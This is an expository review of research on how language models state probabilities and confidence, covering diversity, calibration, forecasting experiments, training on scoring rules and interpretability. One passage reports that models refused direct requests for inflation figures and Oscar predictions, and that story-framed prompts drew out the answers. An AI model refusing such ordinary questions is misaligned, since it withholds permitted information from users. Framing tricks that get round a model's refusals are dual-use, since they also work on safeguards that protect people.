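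Human raters found that adding probabilities increased the variety of poems and stories more than switching from separate requests to a plain list did. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of poems averaged 1.90 for separate requests, 2.07 for plain lists and 2.39 for lists with probabilities. The averages for stories were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06. For jokes they were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so most of the increase again came from the plain list. The study used one model and ten topics for each kind of writing, too few to establish how much the probabilities add.

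*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. After up to 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the valid answers when asked only to list them all, 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3%. Someone who only wants variety can start by asking for a list without probabilities.

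### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. It gave the same number in 94.3% of separate replies. They then asked it once for the whole distribution and used ordinary software to make 200 draws from the stated probabilities. In those draws, each number came up about equally often.

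They measured the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The distance from the even distribution was 0.743 for the separate replies and 0.045 for the software's draws. Two hundred rolls of a fair five-sided die would typically be about 0.06 away by chance, so this test can't distinguish the software's draws from even ones. However, the randomness in those draws came from the software, not the model.

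Jang and colleagues compared ten prompting strategies on this task and four others: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. With the first eight strategies, they asked GPT-4o for one outcome per reply and collected 200 replies for each task.

| Strategy | Mean distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.52 |
| Telling the model how skewed its earlier answers were | 0.47 |
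| Apologizing for unclear instructions and restating the target | 0.48 |
| Describing the skewed answers as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Naming mode collapse and asking the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Showing 20 examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Asking for silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Giving a written sampling procedure | 0.48 |
| Asking for a list of 20 outcomes in one reply | 0.03 |
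| Asking for the probabilities and drawing with software | 0.03 |

The written procedure is sound, but it failed because the model couldn't supply the random number it requires. For the 70/30 choice, the procedure told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.70. The numbers the model wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so following the procedure led to A every time.

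The token probabilities show why a higher temperature doesn't help either. Without any instruction about proportions, GPT-4o's most probable option in the 70/30 task was about 665 times as probable as the other. Asking for 70/30 raised the ratio to about 2.5 million. Lowering it to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. The stated proportions only determined which single answer the model gave. When the researchers swapped them, the answer changed from A in all 200 replies to B in all 200.

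*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this kind of error in token probabilities. In one example, someone draws a marble blindly from a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o assigned "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the right value was about 50%.

Describing the distribution was easy in Jang and colleagues' ten-strategy test because the model had to do little more than copy the target from the prompt. Their survey experiment was harder. It used 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, each with five possible answers. GPT-4o first answered every question as 100 invented people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers were at an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. A single request for the distribution of public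 opinion, with no invented people, reduced the distance to 0.22, and the verbalized sampling prompt reduced it to 0.23.

When some of the questions were repeated, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of 100 combinations of person and question. Six demographic facts fit many real people who disagree with each other, and the repeated answer leaves out that disagreement, even though any one of those people might be just as consistent.

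### Training models to sample

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to use training to close the gap between the distribution a model states and the one it samples from. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. For five of six common distribution families, the model named the family and its parameters correctly in at least 90% of cases, but its samples were far off. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The best method they tried without training removed only 19% of the sampling error.

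Their training method draws a group of replies to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how rare its outcome was among the others. If q is the target probability of the outcome and p is its share of the other replies in the group, the reward is

2 × (q − p).

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 11 replies contains ten As and one B. For each A, nine of the other ten replies are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. For the B, none of the other replies match, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training then makes B more likely and A less likely. Giving the whole group one shared score would not work, because this training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and every difference would be zero.

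One to three hours of training on a graphics processor reduced the probability of heads for the biased coin from 67.8% to 4.1%, still eight times the target. On 100 targets from distribution families not used in training, a sizeable gap remained: the median distance from the target was 0.38 more than a perfect sampler would show by chance. Arabi and colleagues report that the training left the model's general abilities largely intact.

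### Spreading probability over candidate answers

When a question has one right answer, listing alternatives may improve the model's stated confidence, because the model has to divide the probability among them. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) told models to reason about all possible answers and give each a confidence, with the total equal to 1. For open-ended questions, the list also included "None of the above" to cover any answer the model had left out. They took the answer with the highest confidence as the model's final answer.

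They compared this prompt with one that asks for a single answer and its confidence, and another that asks for two guesses and their probabilities. The table gives the calibration error (ECE, lower is better), first on multiple-choice questions and then on open-ended ones.

| Model | One confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 / 0.630 | 0.393 / 0.570 | 0.202 / 0.331 |
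| Qwen3-30B | 0.313 / 0.519 | 0.302 / 0.477 | 0.171 / 0.274 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 / 0.277 | 0.178 / 0.186 | 0.136 / 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241 / 0.285 | 0.195 / 0.242 | 0.143 / 0.094 |

Calibration improved for every model on both kinds of question, while accuracy stayed about the same. Asking for the full distribution also made it more likely that right answers ranked above wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.648 when it stated one confidence and 0.760 when it gave the full distribution.

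Much of the improvement in calibration may come from simple arithmetic. A model might give its first answer 90% and its second 20%. If the numbers have to add up to 100% and both shrink in proportion, the first falls to about 82%. Lowering the confidence of an overconfident model tends to help. Wang and colleagues tested this by no longer requiring the numbers to add up to 100%, and GPT-4.1's error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When they then divided each number by the total themselves, the error fell to 0.109, lower than when the model did the adjustment.

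Rescaling afterwards separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.674 with rescaling, 0.718 when the model produced numbers that added up to 1, and 0.733 with the unadjusted numbers. Requiring the numbers to add up to 1 helps calibration, but its effect on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones depends on the task. The advantage in calibration remained when the team trained models with rewards for accurate confidence.

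### Stated probabilities and the model's own answers

When a model lists answers to a factual question with a probability for each, researchers can check each probability against how often answers given that probability are right. A joke has no right answer, so a 10% probability beside it might instead mean how often the joke appears in human writing, or how often the model would tell it if asked for one joke.

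Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied requests to name a US state. They averaged the probabilities that models listed over ten trials and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. They measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and becomes very large when one distribution leaves out outcomes that the other contains. The divergence for Claude 4 Sonnet was 0.122. Giving every state the same probability would have produced a divergence of 0.438, so the model's listed probabilities reflected some of the variation in how often the states appear in the web text.

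When asked for a single answer in 500 separate requests, the model mostly named a few states, and the divergence of its answers from the web frequencies was 16.16. For GPT-4.1, the divergence was 0.132 for its listed probabilities and 14.89 for its single answers. The listed probabilities thus resembled how often people write about each state more than how often the model names it. This match doesn't establish that the lists recover the base model's distribution, because RedPajama is only a stand-in for the models' training data and the web frequencies are counts of mentions rather than of answers to the question.

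Jang and colleagues made a more direct comparison on the opinion questions, using two open models. The distribution Qwen3-8B described was an average distance of 0.507 from the pooled answers it gave when responding as invented people. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.556. The distances fell to 0.291 and 0.375 when the researchers varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the position of the description of the person. The described distribution is therefore somewhat related to what the model can produce under varied prompts, but it is a poor guide to how often a fixed prompt will produce each answer. For example, a joke listed at 10% may never appear when a user asks for one joke at a time.

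## Effects on forecasts of future events

A forecast is a probability, so if asking a model to state its uncertainty changes that probability, it changes the answer. A forecast is also easier to judge than a probability attached to a joke, because the predicted event later happens or doesn't.

Many requests about uncertainty encourage caution by warning the model about overconfidence or telling it to think about what could go wrong. However, a more cautious forecast is not always more accurate.

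### Hedging and the Brier score

Suppose that events of a certain kind happen with frequency π, and a model gives each of them a probability of p. The expected Brier score is

π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = π(1 − π) + (p − π)².

The term π(1 − π) comes from the unpredictability of the events and is the same for every forecast. The term (p − π)² is the penalty for stating a probability p that differs from the true frequency π. It is zero when p equals π, so stating the true frequency gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

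Now suppose a warning about overconfidence moves the model's forecast from 80% to 70%.

| How often the events happen | Expected score at 80% | Expected score at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The warning improves the model's score by 0.01 if the events happen 70% of the time, because the model was overconfident, but worsens it by 0.03 if they happen 90% of the time, because the model was already too cautious.

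The evidence is mixed on whether models' forecasts are usually overconfident or underconfident. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which stated forecasts were often overconfident. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports the opposite tendency, based on a comparison with prices on Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Although the prompts included news and the market prices, the models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100% even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the prices.

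The published comparison covers only outcomes that happened, where a lower probability always scores worse. It can't establish that the models were too cautious unless it also shows that they gave higher probabilities than the market to outcomes that didn't happen.

### A test of 38 prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether the wording of a prompt affects forecast accuracy in four 2024 models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. One asked whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024, and another whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on 15 December than on 8 December. All the questions resolved in December 2024, months after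 the models' training data ended.

The control prompt asked for "a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%" and specified the output format. The other 37 prompts added to this request or reworded it. Four of them dealt directly with uncertainty:

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty quantification | "provide a prediction interval in which you quantify the uncertainty of your prediction" |
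| Sources of uncertainty | "explicitly list three different types of uncertainty" |
| Metacognition | "Reflect on how you arrived at your prediction and consider if anything was overlooked" |
| Overconfidence | "Be cautious of overconfidence by carefully considering uncertainties in your prediction" |

The uncertainty quantification prompt then asked the model to derive a single probability from its interval. The prompt on sources of uncertainty listed missing or unclear information, flaws in the model's reasoning, and unexpected events.

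For each question and model, the researchers subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the other prompt's score. They then estimated each prompt's average effect with a statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between models. In the table below, a negative change is an improvement.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.134 | – |
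| Overconfidence | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Sources of uncertainty | 0.142 | −0.005 |
| Metacognition | 0.149 | −0.005 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 0.156 | −0.006 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.172 | −0.011 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | 0.175 | +0.033 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 0.199 | +0.030 |

None of the four uncertainty prompts produced a statistically significant change. The standard error was about 0.0055, so the result for uncertainty quantification is compatible with anything from an improvement of about 0.017 to a worsening of about 0.005. The experiment rules out large benefits from these prompts in these models, but it was too small to detect a benefit of 0.005.

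The four prompts did not make the forecasts more cautious either. The average distance from 50% was slightly larger with the warning about overconfidence than with the control, and larger still with the uncertainty quantification prompt. Only two of the 37 prompts moved forecasts closer to 50% than the control. The larger of these two shifts came from a warning not to let initial values or assumptions influence the prediction, which reduced the distance to 0.119 and left accuracy almost unchanged (+0.001).

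Only two prompts had significant effects in the main analysis, and both made forecasts worse. Under the Bayesian prompt, the model had to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. Under the "propose, evaluate and select" prompt, it had to propose five candidate answers with reasons, evaluate each, and choose the most promising.

The Bayesian prompt did harm mostly by making forecasts more extreme. Let d be a forecast's distance from 50%. If the forecast is on the right side, meaning above 50% for an event that happens or below it for one that doesn't, its Brier score is 0.25 + d² − d. On the wrong side, the score is 0.25 + d² + d. Both scores include the penalty d², so moving away from 50% improves the average score only if forecasts are on the right side often enough. Forecasts of 70% have to be on the right side more than 60% of the time to score better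 on average than forecasts of 50%.

The average d², estimated roughly from the paper's means and standard deviations, was about 0.036 for the control prompt and 0.063 for the Bayesian prompt. This increase of 0.027 accounts for nearly all of the 0.030 by which the score worsened, so the more extreme forecasts were hardly any better at pointing in the right direction.

With the instruction to reason step by step, the average d² rose by about 0.017, yet the estimated score improved by 0.011, so most of the extra distance must have been in the right direction. With "propose, evaluate and select", the estimated score worsened by 0.033, and the rise in average d², only about 0.015, accounts for less than half of that. The rest must have come from forecasts that pointed in the wrong direction more often or more strongly.

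In the main analysis, three prompts improved forecasts by between 0.011 and 0.014, but none of these improvements was significant after correction for the 37 comparisons. A simpler analysis found significant improvements for the same three prompts, in which the models were asked to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur (−0.019), to give the historical frequency of similar events before considering the details of the case (−0.016), or to state a general principle to guide their reasoning (−0.015). However, the simpler analysis treated all the comparisons for a prompt as independent, although the four models had answered the same questions.

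The paper's main results table appears to apply that correction twice. For the question about 100 similar cases, the test statistic of −2.563 corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.010, but the table lists 0.128 as uncorrected and 0.774 as corrected. A single correction gives 0.128, which is still above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the error doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

The models had little skill on these questions under any prompt. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On some questions, such as those about daily temperatures, a forecaster without recent data can do little better than chance.

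### The missing comparison

Because the control prompt already asked for a percentage, the experiment compared that request with more elaborate versions of it. It can't show how asking for a percentage affects a forecast. To find out, researchers would also have to ask the model the same questions with a prompt that requests only a "yes" or "no".

Asking a model to state its uncertainty can improve its Brier score, where lower is better, even if its forecasts rest on the same information. If events happen 70% of the time and a model always answers "yes", counting each answer as 100% gives a score of 0.30. Stating 70% each time gives 0.21. A fairer comparison would convert each stated probability to "yes" or "no" at the 50% mark and count the correct answers with and without the request. A lower count with the request would mean that it had turned some correct forecasts into wrong ones.

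Researchers could also try to recover a probability from the yes-or-no version by asking the question many times and counting the answers, but tuned models tend to repeat a single answer. They could instead compare the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but the experiment with fixed answers showed that the surrounding prompt strongly affects these probabilities.

Three newer papers vary related features, but the prompts they describe all ask for a number. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses events from ForecastBench and asks for a decimal probability for each event and for reworded and logically related versions of it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares asking for one probability with asking for five estimates and a weight for each. Its questions are about everyday situations rather than future events.

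*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses two prompts to request probabilities about a patient, a plain one and one that announces that the answers will be scored by squared error. When Schoenegger and colleagues added a similar announcement to their forecasting questions, the Brier score changed by +0.006, which was not significant.

### Forecasts in the form of stories

An earlier experiment, reported in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024), compared two prompts that didn't ask for a probability. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, when their training data ended in September 2021, to predict winners at the Academy Awards of March 2022. The direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the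 winner. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times.

| Award | GPT-4 named the winner, direct prompt | GPT-4 named the winner, story prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference comes from refusals and evasive replies. For Best Actor, nearly half of the replies to the direct prompt made no prediction, and 26% named several people. Of the 26 replies that named one actor, 19 (73%) correctly named Will Smith. But refusals can't explain the whole gain. For Best Actress, 40% of the direct replies made no prediction, and the right name appeared in about 22% of the remaining replies, compared with 42% of all the stories.

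The 100 runs also aren't 100 separate forecasts, because the experiment covers five awards from one ceremony. GPT-3.5's stories named the wrong supporting actor 83% of the time, so asking for a story can produce a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one.

The Oscar ceremony had taken place before the researchers ran the prompts, so some coverage of it may have reached the training data. Pham and Cunningham tested for this by asking the models about lottery numbers, a basketball tournament and box-office results from after the training cut-off, and the models could not answer correctly. This makes a leak less likely, but the training data could still have included the Oscar results without those other facts.

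The researchers also used stories to obtain monthly US inflation figures, which both models refused to give when asked directly. Most of the figures were wrong when the story was about an unnamed economist lecturing to students. When it was about a speech by Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, GPT-4's answers varied widely. For October 2021, the 5th to 95th percentiles ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. The answers were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the figures lower and less accurate.

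The choice of speaker thus changed the forecast without adding any economic data, which fits the account in which a prompt shifts weight between kinds of text. That account also suggests a risk in using stories. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes anecdotal signs that GPT-3.5 wrote from the standpoint of the present even when told to produce a text from the future, and tentatively suggests that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, the winner in a story may depend partly on what makes a good scene.

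### What has changed since 2024

Developers have since replaced all the models in these prompt experiments. The most recent was o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Schoenegger and colleagues tested it, the smaller o1-mini and four other models in a second study, using 18 longer prompts on the same 100 questions. These included combinations of the better prompts from the first study, prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools, and prompts from other forecasting papers.

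None of the 18 prompts significantly improved the forecasts. People with a record of unusually accurate forecasting wrote one that called for the odds of the event under several other conditions and then a final estimate. That prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023. The researchers report that results for the two reasoning models were largely the same as for the others.

Many current models write reasoning text by default, so even a plain request for a percentage may lead them to weigh arguments. GPT-4o often did this only when told to. An instruction to consider uncertainties might therefore add little, or it might have more effect than before because the model has more text in which to follow it. Current forecasting systems also often give the model news, which the 38 prompts did not. Only repeating the experiment on 2026 models could show whether its results still hold.

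### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train a model to give better probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Each prompt contained a question, the rules for resolving it, and summaries of articles published before the forecast date. The test prompts were the same before and after training, so changes in prompt wording can't explain any difference in the forecasts.

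During training, the model wrote eight forecasts for each question. The algorithm scored each one against the known outcome, subtracted the group's average score, and made forecasts with above-average scores more likely. The reward depended only on the final probability, not on the reasoning text. In one version, the reward was the negative squared error.

A simplified example with three forecasts of 90%, 70% and 50% shows how this can teach a model to hedge by the right amount. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.01, −0.09 and −0.25. Relative to their average, these are +0.107, +0.027 and −0.133, so training favours 90%. If the event doesn't happen, the relative rewards are −0.293, +0.027 and +0.267, so training favours 50%. Over many similar questions where the event happens 70% of the time, the relative rewards average −0.013, +0.027 and −0.013, so training favours 70% overall, even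 though that forecast never earns the highest reward on any single question.

| Model | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Trained on the logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |

Training on the Brier score improved the Brier score by 0.0213 (95% confidence interval 0.0118 to 0.0314) and reduced calibration error by about half. Training on the logarithmic score reduced calibration error by 60%. This score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident errors severely. AUROC, which here measures whether events that happened received higher probabilities than events that didn't, rose only slightly. Training on three other proper scoring rules also improved the Brier score, to between 0.1677 and 0.1731.

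Of the events in the test, 28.5% happened. A forecaster who knew only this rate could answer 28.5% every time and get a Brier score of 0.204. The model's score was 0.018 better than that before training and 0.039 better after training on the Brier score.

Part of the gain may come from learning how often such events happen. In the training questions, 27.0% of the events happened, nearly the same share as in the test, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. For the model trained with the Brier reward, Turtel and colleagues estimate that correcting systematic bias lowered the score by 5.75%, better use of relevant information by 3.70%, and less random variation by 0.44%. Correcting for this base rate could make forecasts worse on questions where most of the events happen, and the paper lists the base rate among the conditions that may limit its results.

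The researchers repeated the training three times with each of the two main rewards. Calibration error averaged 0.0426 with the logarithmic reward and 0.0655 with the Brier reward. The logarithmic reward also had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), so the Brier reward's narrow lead in the table isn't reliable. Without any training or change of prompt, taking the median of five forecasts from the original model improved its Brier score from 0.1861 to 0.1788.

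Training a model on a score clearly affected its forecasts, but announcing a score in the prompt had no clear effect in the 38-prompt test. The two studies used different models, questions and background information, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable. Training changes the model itself according to how its forecasts turned out, while an announcement only adds text to the context. The model may have learned little about how text that mentions a Brier score relates to accurate forecasts.

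Schoenegger and colleagues also tried offering the model a tip of $100 for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, falling by $2 per percentage point to nothing at 50%. Read literally, the offer is an improper scoring rule because it pays more for extreme forecasts. The forecasts' average distance from 50% rose from 0.134 to 0.160, and the estimated Brier score got worse by 0.006, though that change was not significant.

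### Forecasts from token probabilities

A model that writes "60%" may have given almost as much probability to "70%". Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used the token probabilities of all the candidate percentages instead of only the one the model would write. Their forecast is the weighted average

P = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Pᵢ is a candidate percentage and wᵢ is its token probability. If "60%" has a weight of 0.5, "70%" 0.3 and "80%" 0.2, the forecast is 67%, whereas greedy decoding gives 60%. The standard deviation of the candidates, about 8 percentage points in this example, serves as a measure of uncertainty about the forecast.

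This method still requires asking the model for a probability, because it uses the probabilities of the numbers the model might write in reply, not those of "Yes" and "No".

On 72 test forecasts, the system had a Brier score of 0.186, while plain GPT-4o had 0.236. The system was built on GPT-4o, but it also searched for trends and news, and the researchers had fitted a correction to its probabilities using a similar number of other forecasts with known outcomes. Either addition could account for much of the gain, and the paper doesn't test the weighted average separately. GPT-OSS-120B also scored 0.186 before training, but on different questions, so the scores don't show which system forecasts better.

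A single forecast of 60% can come from strong evidence that the chance is close to 60%, or from weak evidence that is consistent with a wide range of probabilities. Dai and colleagues trained a small separate model to distinguish these cases. It takes the question and another model's stated forecast and produces a distribution over possible probabilities. The distribution's average is the corrected forecast, and its spread is the uncertainty about that forecast.

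Beta distributions, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, can have the same average but different spreads. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 percentage points. A single outcome provides little information about which curve is right, because the expected score depends only on the average. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained on how widely human forecasts varied on the Metaculus forecasting site and how much prices moved on the Polymarket prediction market. They report that the resulting spread predicted forecasting errors more reliably than a model's stated confidence did.

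### Uncertainty in written rationales

Accurate forecasters may also write more about uncertainty in their rationales. *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026) compared rationales from four forecasting systems on 1,367 questions. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, built the best forecaster in the comparison. The other three used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked ten themes by how prominent they were in each rationale.

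The themes came from CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist for human forecasters that covers habits such as comparing similar cases, using statistical models and reviewing past errors. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes the checklist's use in training participants in a forecasting tournament. Schwarz counted how often each of three themes related to uncertainty ranked among the top three in a rationale.

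| Theme | FutureSearch | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways the forecast could be wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Rare, unexpected events | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Sum | 61% | 15% | 9% | 7% |

This is a correlation, and Schwarz says he doesn't know whether the extra discussion of uncertainty causes the better forecasts. FutureSearch's rationales have sections for the strongest arguments for "yes" and for "no", so the counts partly reflect a fixed format. The sums may also count a rationale twice if it has two of the themes in its top three.

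In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, another language model scored the forecasting models' reasoning on a five-point scale. GPT-5 scored 0.20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on recognizing uncertainty, but 0.95 points higher on combining the evidence into an argument.

The 38-prompt test gives better evidence of causation because it changed the instructions while keeping the models and questions the same. Asking the models to imagine both how the event happened and how it failed to happen lowered the Brier score by 0.008, and asking for reasons for and against lowered it by 0.009. Both estimates are in the same direction as Schwarz's correlation, but neither is statistically significant, and both come from 2024 models.

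## How the model computes the confidence it states

When a model writes "90%" after an answer, the number could be a readout of the answer's token probabilities, the result of a separate internal computation that assesses the answer, or a habitual phrase that has little to do with the particular answer. Each explanation predicts different activity inside the model.

| Source of the number | Predicted internal activity |
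|---|---|
| Readout of token probabilities | The activity that produces the answer also determines the number. Other activity adds little to a prediction of the number from the token probabilities. |
| Separate self-evaluation | Activity that forms after the answer predicts the number better than the token probabilities do, and changing it changes the number. |
| Habitual phrase | The activity that produces the number is nearly the same for every question, and it makes little difference whether the answer is right. |

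A stated confidence can also have more than one source. For example, a model might start from the 95% it usually states and lower it when its evaluation of its own answer is unfavourable.

### Methods for looking inside a model

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in the text, and each of the model's layers updates the list. A layer can use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, but not from later ones. The final layer's activations at the last token determine the probability of each possible next token.

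To build a linear probe, researchers record the model's activations at one position and layer for many questions. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict a known quantity, such as the confidence the model stated. R² is the share of the variation in that quantity that the probe predicts. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

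Activation steering tests whether a model uses the information about confidence in its activations when it states a number. Researchers subtract the average activations in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it processes a new case. If the stated number rises when they add the difference and falls when they subtract it, the activations affect the number.

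In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another. They might first corrupt the answer in the input so that the model's stated confidence drops sharply, then restore the original activations at one position and measure how much the confidence recovers. They can also swap in activations from a different question.

Attention blocking stops one position from receiving information from another. If the stated confidence changes, the blocked route affected it, but if there is no change, the information may have travelled by another route.

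### From the answer to the number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods mainly to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The model answered trivia questions, getting 77.4% right. Each question and the model's answer then went into a new prompt, with instructions to choose one of ten confidence phrases without reasoning. The phrases separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

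The experiments centre on the line break between the answer and the request. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the later request. If they already contain the confidence that the model later states, the model must have computed it before the request. The alternative is that the model computes its confidence only at the colon just before it writes the phrase.

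The results support the earlier computation, which has three steps.

1. **Gathering.** The model brings information from the answer tokens to the line break. To test this, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they blocked the line break's attention to the answer, the digit changed in about 20% of cases, with the largest effect around layers 22 to 28. Blocking an unimportant route changed it in about 10%.
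2. **Holding.** The activations at the line break then carry the confidence. Steering them raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, while steering one token later had no effect. In the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer tokens with averages, and confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the loss, and restoring those of the next token recovered none.
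3. **Retrieval.** The model brings the information from the line break to the final colon. Blocking this route in the short prompt changed the digit in about 21% of cases, mostly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed it in only about 10%, no more than the unimportant route did. The model therefore doesn't seem to compute its confidence afresh at the colon.

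To check whether the activations at the line break represented confidence in the answer or the content of the answer, the researchers swapped them between questions. Activations from a low-confidence case lowered the stated confidence in a high-confidence case, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between cases with similar confidence had much less effect, even though the answers differed.

Information also reaches the stated confidence by routes other than the line break. With the longer ten-phrase prompt, blocking all later positions from taking information from the last answer token changed the stated phrase in 50% of cases. When only the line break could take information from that token, the phrase changed in 20% of cases. The direct route from the line break to the colon made no detectable difference in this prompt, perhaps because the information passed through the hundred or more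 tokens of instructions in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard retrieval from the line break as the dominant mechanism in the settings they tested, but the 24.3% recovery leaves much of the confidence unexplained.

They also conclude that the model computes its confidence automatically while it writes the answer. The evidence for this is less direct, because they recorded the activations while the model read its answer in a new prompt. They began that prompt by telling the model that it would see a question and its earlier answer. This opening doesn't mention confidence, but it draws attention to the answer, and the activations might be different when the model first writes it.

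### More than the token probabilities

To test the readout explanation, the researchers summarized the answer's token probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these summaries predicted 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break predicted a further 38%.

A second test steered, patched and overwrote the activations at the colon directly before the answer. These activations produce the probabilities of the first answer token, so changing them should change the stated confidence if the readout account is correct. None of the three interventions changed it.

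These results make a simple readout unlikely, but they don't show that the extra 38% comes from a better assessment. The six summaries cover only the tokens the model wrote, not the probabilities of rival answers. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70, it may matter whether "Sydney" has 0.25 or many cities share the remaining 0.30. The stated phrases were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer tokens.

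The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering had a weaker effect. The results were less clear in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes reasoning text before its answer. Restoring the line break's activations recovered much of the model's stated confidence, but overwriting them with an average did not disrupt it. Information about the stated confidence built up over the reasoning text and was strongest at its last token, so the model could probably use the reasoning directly.

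### Confidence that nobody asked for

If a model evaluates its answers without being asked, that evaluation might also affect its behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran and colleagues, tested this by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. The researchers measured token confidence in the chosen option, adjusted it to improve calibration, and used a separate prompt to ask the models how confident they were.

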